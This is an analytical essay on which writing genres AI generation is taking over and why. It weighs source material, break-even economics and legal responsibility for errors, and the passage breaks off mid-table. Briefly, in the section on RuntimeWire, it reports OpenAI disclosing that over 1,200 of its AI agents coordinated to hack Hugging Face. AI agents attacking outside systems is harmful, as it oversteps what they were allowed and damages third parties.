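### Why templates stopped at a few genres

In 2016 Jim Kennedy, the AP's head of strategy, told Nieman Lab of a goal to automate 80% of the agency's content by 2020. He called the goal "more aspirational than real", and a spokeswoman later acknowledged it was probably unrealistic. Template systems never came near that share of general news.

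Few subjects have a data feed, and a template only works if the events are alike. A town council meets regularly and its papers are public, but one meeting may be about a sewer contract and the next about the name of a park, so nobody can write the sentences in advance. There also have to be enough events to justify the work of writing and testing the rules, which made sense for 4,000 earnings reports a quarter but wouldn't for a dozen planning disputes.

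Even within a suitable genre, templates worked only for ordinary events. If a company was in an unusual situation, such as a major bankruptcy, AP editors could take it off the automated list and assign a journalist. Quakebot had no such protection in June 2017, when the Los Angeles Times reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Santa Barbara that had happened in 1925. A scientist had corrected the earthquake's location in the official records, and the correction went out as a new alert dated 2025, an error a person would have noticed.

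### From tables to documents

The routine-task argument in its original form no longer holds, because language models can write texts that aren't routine. Autor, Levy and Murnane had put legal writing among the non-routine tasks, which computers help people do but don't take over. A language model learns from examples, so it can draft a contract or a news story without anyone spelling out the rules.

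The claim about facts did survive, but ready material now includes press releases, court filings, transcripts and reporters' notes as well as tables. Poynter (2024) concluded that as the cost of producing text falls, journalists' job becomes finding what is new, and they can leave the formatting to software.

Publishers have responded by collecting documents. The database that Mediahuis is building for its news agents includes parliaments and companies, and may also take in a consumer organisation, a university and the social media accounts of leading politicians, according to Tobitt. These are all institutions or public figures with something to announce. A newsroom that relied on such a database would probably miss a tenant's complaint about a landlord, because tenants don't issue press releases.

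The Mediahuis project also complicates the view, because it means that publishers choose to create some of their source material. Council meetings took place long before 2022, but few newsrooms had transcripts of them until transcription software became cheap. If a publisher can pay to make material ready, then a genre's readiness depends partly on how much the publisher expects to earn.

### The rewrite desk in Cleveland

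Newspapers once employed rewrite staff, who took down what reporters told them over the telephone and turned it into prose. The Plain Dealer in Cleveland, which publishes online as Cleveland.com, revived the job in January 2026 with a language model doing the writing. Its editor, Chris Quinn, hired one person to run the desk. Oremus and Nover (2026) describe the procedure in *A newspaper has a new star writer. It isn't human*. A reporter types up notes and quotations and sends them to the rewrite editor, who has the model turn them into a full draft. The rewrite editor reviews the draft and returns it to the reporter for a final check.

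The paper uses the desk mostly for short, straightforward stories from three suburban and rural counties. Some only require rewriting a press release. Others start with reporting. Hannah Drown, for example, sent in notes on the possible repossession of 41 sheriff's cruisers and got back much of a 600-word article. She still outlines such stories and decides what the news is.

The paper's rule on bylines follows the same distinction. According to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), a reporter who gathered the material gets the only byline, even if the model wrote the text. A reporter who only forwarded a press release or a transcript shares the byline with the "Advance Local Express Desk".

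Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, told CJR that reporters produce as many stories a week as before and have gained an extra day for reporting. Drown spent some of that time at kitchen tables in rural Lorain County, listening to families talk about a proposed land deal. Oremus and Nover found, however, that Quinn expects reporters covering these counties to file four stories a day with AI's help. Several current and former staff members told them that the growing use of AI had harmed quality and morale. Quinn says that a reporter and an editor review every AI draft.

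The newsroom's earlier experiments fit the view well. In February 2023 Quinn described asking AI for an article on the highs and lows of the mayor's performance. According to Cleveland Scene, the results fell short when the AI had to gather details from many primary sources and make editorial judgements. Models were much weaker then, so this failure alone can't show that missing source material was the cause. Later the newsroom adopted tools that found so many story leads that reporters spent more time typing than ever, and the rewrite desk was meant to relieve them.

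The desk can't supply anything missing from the notes or the press release. In September 2026 the paper ran an Express Desk story about a county official's resignation under the name of Kaitlin Durbin, a reporter who said she hadn't known about it or agreed to it. Quinn called the byline a simple mistake caused by a miscommunication between editors, and the paper removed it. Dynamics of Writing's *The Cleveland Plain Dealer’s AI department co-opted a staffer’s byline* (2026) also complained that the story read like a pasted press release and needed actual reporting.

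Diakopoulos told Oremus and Nover that current tools struggle to judge whether a source is credible, what matters to a community and what the main point of a story should be. Even complete notes and press releases don't settle those questions. Quinn gives this as a reason to have a person direct the model and to leave the more in-depth stories mainly to human writers.

### Six minutes from a transcript

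RuntimeWire, an outlet Merket started in May 2026, published a story about OpenAI that was written from ready material. That summer, OpenAI disclosed at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, that more than 1,200 of its AI agents had communicated with one another to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. RuntimeWire had nobody at the conference, so Merket worked from a live transcript.

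Merket told Kahn that RuntimeWire's own agents compared the transcript with information about the speakers, official materials and existing records of the incident. Merket attributes the six-minute turnaround to having built the reporting system before the news arrived, and says the system holds a story back if the evidence is thin or it can't attribute a central fact.

All of this depended on other people's work. OpenAI's staff had investigated the incident and chosen to talk about it, and somebody had arranged for a live transcript. If the company had kept quiet, RuntimeWire would have had nothing to process, and the story would have needed a source inside OpenAI who was willing to talk to a reporter. Merket also had to pick the transcript out of the many documents that appeared that day.

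### Where the view fits and where it fails

The view explains the automation of weather reports and sports results well, and it gives the clearest reason why people still do interviews and undercover reporting. In that work, reporters have to create the source material themselves. If a woman has never told anyone how her employer treated her, there is no account from her for a model to summarise, and an employer with something to hide won't write one. Agents can already send emails and could ask a press office simple questions, so this barrier may weaken for routine enquiries. It's harder to see how an agent could do undercover reporting that requires taking a job in a warehouse.

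Rewrite desks raise a difficulty for this view. If a reporter's typed notes count as ready source material, then every news story has such material by the time anyone sits down to write it, and the view can't explain why some genres are automated before others. Investigations have notes too, yet people still write them. Defenders can answer that the view explains which tasks are automated. On this account, machines take over the writing in every genre, and a genre looks automated when writing is most of the work. But then we would expect machines to draft investigations as well, and the Plain Dealer, which has both the notes and the software, doesn't use generated drafts for its in-depth stories.

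Crime coverage also fits this view poorly. Police statements and court filings are plentiful, detailed and already in writing, but in the newspaper audit crime stories were flagged less than half as often as health stories. Source material is even less able to explain the differences between owners. Universities send the same press releases to everyone, yet most science and technology articles at Boone Newsmedia were flagged, while Hearst's rate across all subjects was below 1%.

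Guest opinion pieces and novels fit this view worst, since neither starts from a data feed or a transcript. For opinion pieces, the best defense of the view is that guest writers have material outsiders don't see. A senator who submits an article on farm subsidies usually has speeches, briefing papers and a settled position, which an assistant can give to a model. This would plausibly explain why politicians and executives were flagged so often. But veteran columnists have years of their own published work as ready source material, and their rate stayed below 0.5%.

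For books, the ebook figures give this view only some support. Its defenders can say that a language model already contains the source material for a travel guide or cookbook, because it has learned from countless descriptions of Lisbon and recipes for lentil soup. Practical nonfiction did rank well above fiction. But models have also learned from a great deal of romantic fiction, and a romance doesn't need facts that a model might lack. By this reasoning romance should rank near the top, yet it was among the lowest categories.

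This view has trouble explaining the timing of automation, even in the genres that fit it best. Newspapers had printed baseball box scores for more than a century before the AP began turning minor-league ones into stories in 2016. Until then, Kennedy told Nieman Lab, the agency "never had any stories" about those games. The source material was ready, but the AP had not thought the games worth a reporter's time.

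## The view that the money each text earns decides

The advertising beside a report on a minor-league baseball game might bring in a dollar or two, which wouldn't cover a reporter's pay for writing it. On this view, AI generation spreads first in genres where each text earns too little to pay a writer and where nobody controls who can publish.

The condition about entry matters because cheap text still has to reach readers. A shop listing or a self-published novel is available to readers soon after its author uploads it, usually without an editor choosing it. Editors at a national newspaper reject most submissions, and they don't accept a text just because it was cheap to produce.

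### The break-even rule

Suppose a publisher expects a text to bring in R over its lifetime. Generating it costs G, and paying a person to check it costs V. Some serious errors survive the check. If that happens with probability p and each such error costs L in refunds, corrections or lost customers, then errors cost pL per text on average. The expected profit is R − G − V − pL, so generated text pays when

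R > G + V + pL

A text by a hired writer pays when R is greater than H, the full cost of the human version, including editing.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the rule works. A description of a replacement vacuum-cleaner hose would earn a shop $2, and a writer would charge $10 for it. Generating the description costs $0.01, and a quick check costs $0.50. One description in a hundred contains a serious error that costs $20, which adds an average of $0.20 per description. The total cost is $0.71, so the shop gains $1.29. It would have lost $8 by hiring a writer, so it would never have commissioned the text.

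Changing only the revenue gives three different results:

| Revenue | Profit with a writer | Profit with the machine | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $15.00 | $5.00 | $14.29 | The machine replaces the writer |
| $2.00 | −$8.00 | $1.29 | A text appears that nobody would have paid a person to write |
| $0.50 | −$9.50 | −$0.21 | Nobody publishes anything |

The top row assumes that both versions earn the same. If shoppers trusted the generated description less, it would still be the better choice as long as it earned more than $5.71. A machine can therefore replace a writer even when its text is clearly worse.

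In the middle row, a tenfold rise in G, the price of the model, would raise the total only from $0.71 to $0.80. The check matters much more. At a wage of $30 an hour, a minute of reading costs 50 cents, and the description stops being worth publishing once the check takes more than about three and a half minutes. Real values of V, p and L vary a great deal between genres, and the argument for this view is strongest where all three are small.

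### Product descriptions

Online shops list huge numbers of items that rarely sell, so product copy should be among the first genres to be automated. Amazon and eBay introduced generative listing tools for their sellers in 2023, and Alibaba's advertising arm had offered merchants an automatic copywriter since 2018.

With such a tool, the seller types in a few attributes, such as material and size, or uploads a photograph. If there is a photograph, a model identifies the object, reads any text in the picture and suggests values for the catalogue's fields. It then writes a title and a description, in several languages if the shop needs them, and the seller accepts or edits the result. A photograph doesn't show whether a jacket is waterproof, so if the seller hasn't said, the model has to leave that out or guess.

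The best evidence on what such text earns comes from *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which analyses seven experiments at a large, unnamed cross-border shopping platform. One of the researchers worked for the platform and two others were its consultants. Most of the platform's goods came directly from Chinese vendors, who supplied pictures with a little Chinese text in them. Nearly half of these products had little or no written description.

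In December 2023 the platform generated descriptions for about 45,000 of these products, chosen at random, in English, Spanish, French, Portuguese and Korean. The experiment ran for a week in each language and included 4,772,937 shoppers who opened one of the product pages. Half saw the page unchanged, and the other half also saw the generated description, placed above the human-written one if there was one.

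Sales per shopper rose by 2.1%, or about one cent. Given the standard error, the true gain could be anywhere from about half a percent to nearly 4%. The share of shoppers who bought something rose by 1.3%, or one extra buyer for every 1,800 shoppers, and buyers did not spend significantly more each. Returns fell by 3.9%. If the descriptions had tricked people into buying things they didn't want, returns would probably have risen.

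These results also give a rough value for R. One cent from each of 2.4 million shoppers is about $25,000, or 11 cents of extra sales per description for the week when spread over 45,000 products in five languages. That is under $6 a year if every week went as well. The full figure would be higher, because only some of the platform's shoppers took part, but it counts sales and not profit, so it would be hard to pay a copywriter out of it.

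The experiment compared pages with more text to pages with less, so it can't show that a generated description sells as well as a good human one. A test of advertising titles came closer to that comparison. For 1.2 million products that it advertised on Google Shopping, the platform kept the sellers' titles on half and had a model rewrite the rest. Sales of the products with rewritten titles were 4.5% lower, a difference that could be chance, and their advertisements got fewer views and clicks. Fang and colleagues suspect that the model, which wasn't tuned for advertising, dropped keywords that shoppers search for. They also think Google may have ranked generated titles lower. The test took place in January 2024, and a current model might well do better.

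Phone notifications are an extreme case of low revenue per text. One or two employees used to spend several hours a month writing a few dozen of them. In the experiment, the model wrote nearly 2.7 million different messages, about one per recipient. The share of recipients who bought something rose by 3%. Sales rose by 1.6%, but that could be due to chance. Even if the increase in sales is real, it comes to about a tenth of a cent per generated message on the day studied. At that level of revenue, nobody can afford to have people write the messages or even read them before they go out.

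So generated text helped where there had been little or no text before, but brought no measurable gain where sellers had already written something usable. Fang and colleagues similarly explain the differences among their experiments by saying that the gain depends on what the model is added to. This pattern fits the middle row of the table better than the top row.

Before 2023, about half of these products had almost no text, even though their pictures and attributes were already available. The explanation from ready source material also predicts that machines will write product copy, but it doesn't explain why they started when they did, because only the cost had changed. The platform has since extended generative AI to other parts of its business, going from a handful of uses in 2023 to more than 60 in 2025.

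### Sites that live on advertising

For a site that sells advertising, R is the number of visits to an article multiplied by what each visit earns. Some publishers now put little labour into such articles. One example is Quartz, a business news site that the Canadian software company Redbrick bought in 2025. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under a single byline on October 8, 2026. They covered topics including dog breeds, the energy sector and stock prices, and most were rewrites of other outlets' work.

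Readers can only infer how the writer produced these articles. The pace suggests heavy use of AI, and a detector classed one feature as entirely machine-written, though that doesn't show how the rest were written. Hobson (2026) points out in *Quartz after the obituary* that the website offers few clues to which articles involved AI.

The day's output came to around 20,000 words, or a little under 400 per article. An eight-hour day leaves about nine minutes for each article, which costs about $4.60 at $30 an hour. Spending an hour on the same rewrite would cost $30. If a thousand visits bring in $10 of advertising, the nine-minute article breaks even at 460 visits and the one-hour article at 3,000.

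Waugh reports that referrals from Google and social media are plunging, which has made journalism on the open web harder to fund. A routine article with 4,000 visits earns $40, enough to pay someone for an hour. If visits fall by half, it earns $20, and by the break-even rule only the nine-minute version is still worthwhile. At 400 visits it earns $4, and neither version covers its cost. Falling traffic therefore pushes a site towards generated text at first, but if the decline continues, that kind of article stops being worth publishing.

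Quartz seems to have put its human effort elsewhere. Its newsletters appear to contain original journalism, and it recently launched a six-part investigative podcast. At the time of the sale it claimed more than a million newsletter subscribers, whom it can reach without Google. The money view predicts this division of labour, with people working where a text earns more. But newsletter subscribers may also care more about who is writing to them, so readers' wish for a human author could also explain it.

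AI can make stories cheaper to find as well as to write. A tool at Reach, a British newspaper group, found a local story about a mill due for demolition on page 33 of a 35-page planning document, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Independent says editors using AI newsroom tools are six times more productive*. If a reporter needs an hour to read such a document and the story will earn $20, nobody reads it. A fall in the cost of either finding or writing can therefore lead to a story that would not otherwise be written. The figure in the title is the Independent's own and refers to "economic" productivity, roughly the money each editor's work brings in. It also covers tools such as a searchable 40-year archive, so it is weak evidence about generated text in particular.

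In small towns, too, a story may earn too little to pay a reporter. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Daily News, the company behind the 45 generated town papers, automates publishing and marketing as well as writing so that one person can run a newsroom. Its editors work part-time, in towns where a full-time reporter's salary might well exceed a paper's revenue.

The newspaper audit supports this argument only weakly. The typical small paper had a flagged share only slightly above that of the typical large one. If low earnings were enough, most small papers should have had much higher shares than large ones. A defender could say that setting up a system has a fixed cost, which only a chain can spread over enough articles. That would help explain the high rate at Boone Newsmedia, but not the very low rate at Hearst, which is also a chain.

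### Coral Hart and the subscription fund

Kindle Unlimited is Amazon's reading subscription. Members pay a monthly fee and read as much as they like from its catalogue, and Amazon pays authors out of a common fund:

author's payment = fund × author's pages read / all pages read

Amazon renamed the service Kindle+ on October 22, 2026, and now pays for audiobook listening from the same fund, according to *Kindle+ for Authors* (Caron, 2026). Authors who enrol an ebook can't sell it in other shops. Lefebvre (2026) warns in *From KU To Wide* that most authors who leave won't immediately replace the income, although the distributor that published it competes with Amazon for authors.

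A subscriber pays nothing extra to try an unknown author, so a new book can start earning before anyone is willing to buy it. Someone who finishes a romance in two days will want another, and an author who has one ready keeps that reader. The system therefore rewards frequent release even without any ranking rule.

Paying by the page also means that books earn less when readers abandon them. Suppose the fund pays half a cent a page. A 300-page novel earns $1.50 from a reader who finishes it and 15 cents from one who gives up on page 30. If the author pays a proofreader $300, the book needs 200 complete readings to cover the fee. A book that nobody has proofread needs almost none, which gives careless publishers a reason to skip proofreading. Because the fund is shared, pages read in generated books reduce what other authors get for theirs, unless Amazon adds money. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘They’re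 likely to get squeezed’*, reports that human authors are losing income to AI books.

A South African romance writer known as Coral Hart has published 371 books with AI since February 2025, according to The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026). Hart had worked in publishing for 14 years and written several dozen books without AI. Hart took three months to learn the models' strengths and build a system that could produce a whole novel.

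Hart decides on the concept, style, characters and chapter outlines. The system then drafts the book, using different models for different jobs. Hart rates ChatGPT for dialogue, Claude for story structure and Grok for sex scenes. In early 2025 the system could write only a paragraph at a time, and now it drafts a full novel in one run. Hart says the first draft is usually not good. AI makes one round of structural edits and another for continuity, looking for dropped plot threads and characters whose eyes have changed colour. A human proofreader then removes phrases that sound machine-written and rewrites some passages.

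Hart attributes the pace to Amazon's algorithm, saying that it "favours those who can produce a new book at least once a month", a remark to the Guardian quoted in Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026). This is one seller's understanding of the ranking, not Amazon's description of it. Hart also says that some authors hire more than a dozen ghostwriters to keep up. If so, the pressure to publish often was already strong enough that authors paid people to write for them, and in those businesses a model would take over work that ghostwriters now do.

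Hart's own figures allow a rough split between the two outcomes. Hart can write 10,000 words a day unaided, enough for one 50,000-word novel in a working week, or about 87 in 20 months. No one keeps up that pace for long, and Hart's earlier output was far lower. Even at that pace, more than 280 of the 371 books would have required AI or hired help.

Hart told AFP, the news agency behind the Straits Times article, of earning more than $1 million so far in 2026, while the Guardian reported "high six figures". Both figures come from Hart, and together they suggest roughly $2,000 to $3,000 per title. A ghostwriter at $30 an hour who took a month over each novel would cost about $5,000. The average title would have lost money at that rate, which puts it in the middle row of the table. Earnings probably varied widely between titles, since one novel reached Amazon's top 100 while most were aimed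 at narrow groups of readers.

Hart isn't typical, and it isn't clear how common such books are. In a study the Guardian also cites, Tuhin Chakrabarty of Stony Brook University and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of recently self-published books contain at least 25% AI-generated text. That is far below the 60% Reimers and Waldfogel found for new Amazon ebooks in 2025, but the two studies used different thresholds and may have sampled different books.

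### Amazon's upload limits

If free entry is half of the explanation, restricting entry should reduce the number of generated books. Amazon has tightened its limits on new titles several times. In 2023 it lowered the maximum to three a day "in order to help protect against abuse", while saying that it had not seen a spike in publishing, according to Publishers Weekly's *KDP will limit daily number of new titles*. In 2025 it lowered the limit to ten a week. *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* (Holloway, 2026) reports that from September 21, 2026, an author can add only two new titles a week in each format, such as ebook or paperback.

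Amazon's announcement of the latest cut did not mention AI, though Holloway thinks the reason has always been clear. Before the cut, *Create a Book*, Amazon KDP's help page on setting up a title, confirmed that a limit existed but did not give the number. Anyone who expected to create many titles regularly could ask for an exception.

A cap of two ebooks a week still allows 104 a year, far more than almost anyone could write by hand. Hart averaged just over four a week, so the cap would roughly halve that rate unless Amazon grants an exception. It will mainly make heavy uploaders drop the titles they expect to earn least. It won't affect someone who publishes one generated travel guide a month, or a large number of newcomers with a few books each.

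Amazon's rule on disclosing AI-generated content hasn't changed since September 2023, according to Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026). The company has instead restricted how many books a person can add. Rakuten Kobo, a smaller rival, screens the books themselves. It rejected 45% of the titles people tried to upload, partly so that its staff could spend their time on human authors, Holloway reports. Such screening moves some of the cost of checking from the uploader to the shop.

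Romance remains a problem for the money view. If frequent release pays best in romance, generated text should be most common there, but romance was among the ebook categories with the least of it. Defenders can answer that romance earns enough to support many human writers, whereas a guide to a small town may sell only a few copies. This answer is incomplete because, by the break-even rule, a machine replaces a writer wherever its version makes more profit, however much the genre earns. Something must be reducing what generated romances earn, whether readers' loyalty to particular authors or weaker writing, and the money view doesn't identify which.

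### Opinion pieces in rich newspapers

The New York Times and the Wall Street Journal can afford writers, and their editors are selective about what they publish. The newspaper audit still found more signs of AI in their opinion pieces than in their news, a difference that low earnings don't seem to explain.

The best reply is that the guest bears the cost of writing a guest piece, not the newspaper. An executive who writes about trade policy wants influence or publicity, and any fee is small compared with the value of the hours spent. If the executive's time is worth $300 an hour, six hours of writing cost $1,800, while one hour of correcting a model's draft costs $300. This saving doesn't depend on how rich the newspaper is, and it grows with the guest's salary.

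This also explains who was flagged. The politicians, executives and scientists at the top of the list have other demands on their time. Veteran columnists, at the bottom, are paid to write and would risk their position by handing the work to a model. An aide would often have drafted a senator's piece anyway, so the relevant cost there may be the aide's wages. In that case the model replaces a ghostwriter, as it may in romance.

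However, this reply makes the view harder to test. The original claim was about what a text earns, which a publisher can look up in its accounts. For guest pieces, R becomes the value of being read by the right people. Nobody can measure that, so the theory can be made to fit almost any result. The view is more useful as a claim about writers' time, namely that text is generated when the person who would otherwise have to write it could use the time better.

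Guest pieces also don't fit the rule's assumption that one party pays all the costs and collects all the revenue. A guest who uses a model saves the five hours, but if the model has invented a quotation, the newspaper has to print the correction, and its editors may not have known that a model was involved.

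## The view that responsibility for errors decides

On this view, people will keep writing the genres where a mistake can ruin a person or a publisher, because someone has to be able to defend every sentence. A wrong temperature in a weather report annoys a few readers, but a report that names the wrong man as a fraudster can end his career and get the publisher sued. A newspaper that prints a quotation invented by a guest writer's chatbot may also owe the person misquoted more than a correction.

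Editors, unions and regulators all make this argument, but for different reasons. Editors worry about the paper's reputation and legal bills. Unions object that reporters take the blame for words a machine generated, and regulators want a person to deal with when a reader complains. Pachal (2026), in *Every new AI launch is making the backlash worse*, argues that newsrooms facing public hostility to AI need a named person who is accountable more than they need a disclosure policy.

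### What it means to answer for a text

When someone challenges a story, the reporter named on it can produce notes, a recording or a document. A reporter who used a model's sentence may have nothing to produce, since models sometimes invent quotations. In a March 2026 column for Columbia Journalism Review, Emily Bell wrote about a European journalist who had apologised for using AI to fabricate quotations, some attributed to her. Bell saw little accountability in blaming a chatbot.

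A reader whose complaint the reporter doesn't resolve can go to a press regulator, where one exists, and then sue. The main British regulator, the Independent Press Standards Organisation, can order a member newspaper to print a correction and decide where it appears. Its code makes editors responsible for outside contributors as well as staff, so an editor can't escape a complaint by showing that a contributor or a contributor's software wrote the sentence.

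All of this depends on having someone to contact. Ryan Merket puts his own name on every RuntimeWire story, although his agents write them, and told Kahn that a wrong or unfair story "is my problem to fix". Other outlets have also retreated from AI bylines, according to Fast Company Middle East, partly because Google's guidance to websites stresses clear authorship and accountability and advises against listing an AI as the author.

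*Anche a Ferrara la giornalista virtuale che firma le notizie* (2026) reports that an Italian news portal employs no journalists and used AI to invent Martina Fogli, its correspondent for the province of Ferrara. The portal's articles have a byline, but anyone they misreported would have no reporter to call and would first have to find out who owns the site.

### Defamation

Defamation is the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. The person suing has to show that the defendant published the statement, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote it.

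The best-known early American cases were against the companies that make the models. In 2023 ChatGPT generated a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. The journalist using it checked the claim and never published it. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because a reasonable reader who had seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors would not have taken the claim as fact. A newspaper could hardly use that defence, since it asks readers to take its reports as fact. Section 230, the federal law that protects American websites from liability for what other people post, probably doesn't protect a publisher whose own system generated the article, though courts have had little chance to rule on this.

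A case in Ireland is closer to ordinary publishing. The broadcaster Dave Fanning sued Microsoft and a news site called BNN Breaking after his photograph appeared on a story about another broadcaster's trial for alleged sexual misconduct. A BNN employee told the New York Times that the site had used a chatbot to paraphrase another outlet's report, and Microsoft's MSN had then promoted the result. BNN went offline in 2024, so Fanning would probably have struggled to recover much from it alone.

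How careless a publisher has to be to be liable for defamation depends on the country and on who is suing. In the United States, a private person generally has to prove at least negligence. A politician or a celebrity has to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. English law doesn't require the person suing to prove fault, but gives publishers a defence if they reasonably believed that publication was in the public interest.

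Automating court reporting carries a particular risk. American and English law protect fair and accurate reports of court proceedings, even when a witness's accusation turns out to be false, but a newspaper can lose that protection if its report is inaccurate. If a model changes "charged with assault" to "convicted of assault", the publisher may have to defend a false statement about a named person. The first explanation gives no reason for caution here, because source material for court stories is plentiful.

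### Labels, bills and press codes

The European Union's duty to label generated text on matters of public interest, set out in Article 50 of its AI Act, has applied since August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that would give the makers of existing AI systems more time to add machine-readable marks to their output, without changing the date for publishers. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

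Text is exempt from this duty if it has gone through "a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. Since a company can hold that responsibility, the party that answers for the text need not be the person who read it. The Act lets a publisher choose between reviewing a text and labelling it, and doesn't reserve any genre for human writers.

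*Artificial Intelligence and Media Freedom* (Zaccaroni, 2026) discusses the AI Act alongside the European Media Freedom Act, which gives news providers a small incentive to review AI-generated text. Before suspending a recognised news provider, very large platforms such as Facebook must give it their reasons and 24 hours to reply. To qualify for this protection, a provider must declare that it does not publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control.

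The NY FAIR News Act, a New York bill that two state legislators promoted in early 2026, goes further than the European rule. It would require both a label on news substantially generated by AI and a review by a human employee before publication. Such a law would face a constitutional challenge. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised, because it interfered with editors' choices about what to publish. Disclosure rules may be more likely to survive a challenge than rules requiring human review.

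Press codes usually bind fewer people than laws do. Article 19 of the Italian journalists' code requires journalists to tell the audience when they have used AI and keeps them responsible for verification. Gianluca Amadori told Puliafito (2025), in *How Italy's journalists' association is regulating AIs*, that the Journalists' Order, which issues the code, can bind only its own members, while publishers get "invitations and recommendations". The code therefore doesn't cover a portal that employs no journalists. That may be why the Italian journalists' union took the case of the invented correspondent to Agcom, the state communications regulator. Rossi (2026), in *Sito di informazione tutto fatto dall'IA*, reported a complaint to Agcom that same week about a news site made entirely by AI.

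### Where newsrooms draw the line

The New York Times does not let AI write its stories. In *Inside The New York Times's A.I. toolkit* (Nguyen, 2025), a member of its AI team promises that its journalism "will always be human-led", which is more a commitment than a reason. The newspaper's rules for its document-search agents suggest that the reason may be responsibility for errors. Reporters have to treat everything the agents find as fallible and check it against the original document, according to Abu-Fadel, and they need legal training before they get access.

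More than 100 Times journalists used one such tool to search about 3 million pages that the Justice Department had released on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. They asked it some 4,500 questions between February and June 2026, and it contributed to at least 20 published stories. Many of its leads failed when reporters checked them. Checking a false lead takes a reporter an afternoon, but publishing it unchecked could link an innocent person to Epstein.

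The Times is less strict about text that summarises its own articles. In August 2026 it was testing a search page that showed a small group of visitors AI-generated summaries of its reporting. Tani (2026), in *New York Times tests out AI-generated search summaries*, found that some of the paper's journalists were alarmed. Editors have already checked the stories that the summaries draw on, which lowers the risk, but a summary can still misstate a story.

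The New York Times also bars outside contributors from using generative AI. In November 2026 readers accused an opinion contributor of breaking this rule because the detector Pangram had classed over 70% of his essay as AI-generated. He told Harrison Dupré that he had not used AI and that the essay had gone through several rounds of revision with the paper's editors (*Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, 2026). Whether or not he used AI, the editors could check the essay's facts without knowing how he had drafted it, so responsibility for errors can't be the whole reason for the ban on contributors.

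In August 2026, The Wall Street Journal confirmed that opinion writers may use AI without telling readers, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing*. The financier Stanley Druckenmiller had acknowledged using it for a piece in the paper. He signed the piece and can be criticised for it, which may be all the accountability the Journal thinks it needs. Most editors seem to want more. Nieman Lab asked 24 American newspapers, and none of the editors who replied would accept AI-written opinion pieces, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*. These papers all publish under American defamation law, so their disagreement must come from something other than legal risk.

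Journalists' unions have tried to write responsibility into their contracts. Politico's contract required 60 days' notice before management introduced AI that would substantially change people's jobs. It also required human oversight and compliance with the newsroom's ethical standards when AI was used to gather news. The union took Politico to arbitration over AI-written live summaries of political events in 2024 and a tool that generated policy reports for paying subscribers. Politico's editors testified that the newsroom's editorial standards shouldn't apply to these experiments. In late 2025 the arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract on both notice and oversight.

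Politico argued, in effect, that it could publish text under a news organisation's name without the newsroom having to answer for it. The ruling rejected that defence only because the contract had a clause to enforce. Without such a clause, a union has much weaker grounds for a challenge. At the New York Times, the Tech Guild, which represents around 700 staff, has filed a charge accusing management of withholding information about how the company uses AI, according to Slashdot's *The AI Fight Brewing Inside the New York Times*. Aspen Digital reports that unions at the Times, ProPublica and McClatchy have raised formal concerns, and that the industry is still working out what counts as oversight.

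In October 2026, union members at two Ohio newspapers, the Akron Beacon Journal and the Record-Courier, withheld their bylines for 14 days to protest DeeperDive, a chatbot that their owner, USA TODAY Co., had put on the papers' websites. They had written the articles themselves, but they objected to the chatbot's summaries, which appeared with their stories and, in the words of the unit chair, Tawney Beans, "don't meet our standards as reporters". Editor & Publisher's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines for 14 days over journalistic integrity concerns* gives the union's account. A reader who finds a mistake in a summary will probably blame the person named above it, who didn't write it and may have no power to correct it.

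Some union arguments are not about responsibility. *How the U.S.'s biggest news union is fighting an AI onslaught* (Tameez, 2026) quotes Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, the largest American news union, urging publishers not to "lean into the very unpopular thing". His argument is about what readers want. Unions also have jobs to protect, and requiring human review protects some of those jobs whether or not it prevents errors.

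### Redazione Zero

Redazione Zero, an Italian outlet run by AI agents, is a good test of this view because its publisher, Emilio Salmeri, has accepted nearly everything else about automation. Its charter still bans crime and court reporting and any detail that could identify a child. It also limits health coverage, including information on dosages.

Salmeri's explanation fits this view. He told Kahn that "the hardest rules of the charter sit exactly where my responsibility is greatest". According to Abu-Fadel, readers who challenge an article get a reply within 48 hours. Salmeri makes the final decision on whether to correct or withdraw the article, because he doesn't want the system to judge itself.

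The rival explanations do not easily account for the ban on court reporting. Italian courts produce plenty of documents, and other outlets publish court reports that could be summarised. Redazione Zero could generate a court story with the same models as a budget story and at about the same cost, and crime usually attracts readers. Readers who have accepted an outlet with no human writers would presumably accept either kind of story, but an error in a court story has different consequences from an error in a budget story.

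The charter removes only part of the risk, since a political story can also accuse a minister of taking bribes. The charter is also one man's decision about a small site he calls experimental. Other owners with the same worry have hired someone to read the drafts or read them themselves. In Montreal, the editor of Journal Métro is its only human employee and verifies each generated draft. Tucson Daily Brief publishes routine summaries of other outlets' news automatically and saves human review for stories with more at stake.

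Redazione Zero meets one condition for the AI Act's labelling exemption, because Salmeri holds editorial responsibility. It is doubtful whether a charter and automated checks count as "editorial control". The outlet labels its work as AI-generated anyway, so it doesn't need the exemption.

### A responsible person who reads nothing

Salmeri's position also shows a weakness in the view. If a publisher can accept responsibility for stories he has never read, then responsibility doesn't require a human to write them, or even to read them. Editors of large newspapers have always answered for pages they hadn't seen, and a company could likewise appoint someone to take the blame for 10,000 articles a day.

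The usual reply is that whoever pays for an error will change what gets published. The break-even rule shows how, again with invented numbers. Suppose a court report earns $20 and costs 10 cents to generate. Suppose also that one unchecked report in a thousand falsely accuses someone, and that each false accusation costs $50,000 in legal fees and damages.

| Report | Check | Expected cost of errors | Profit |
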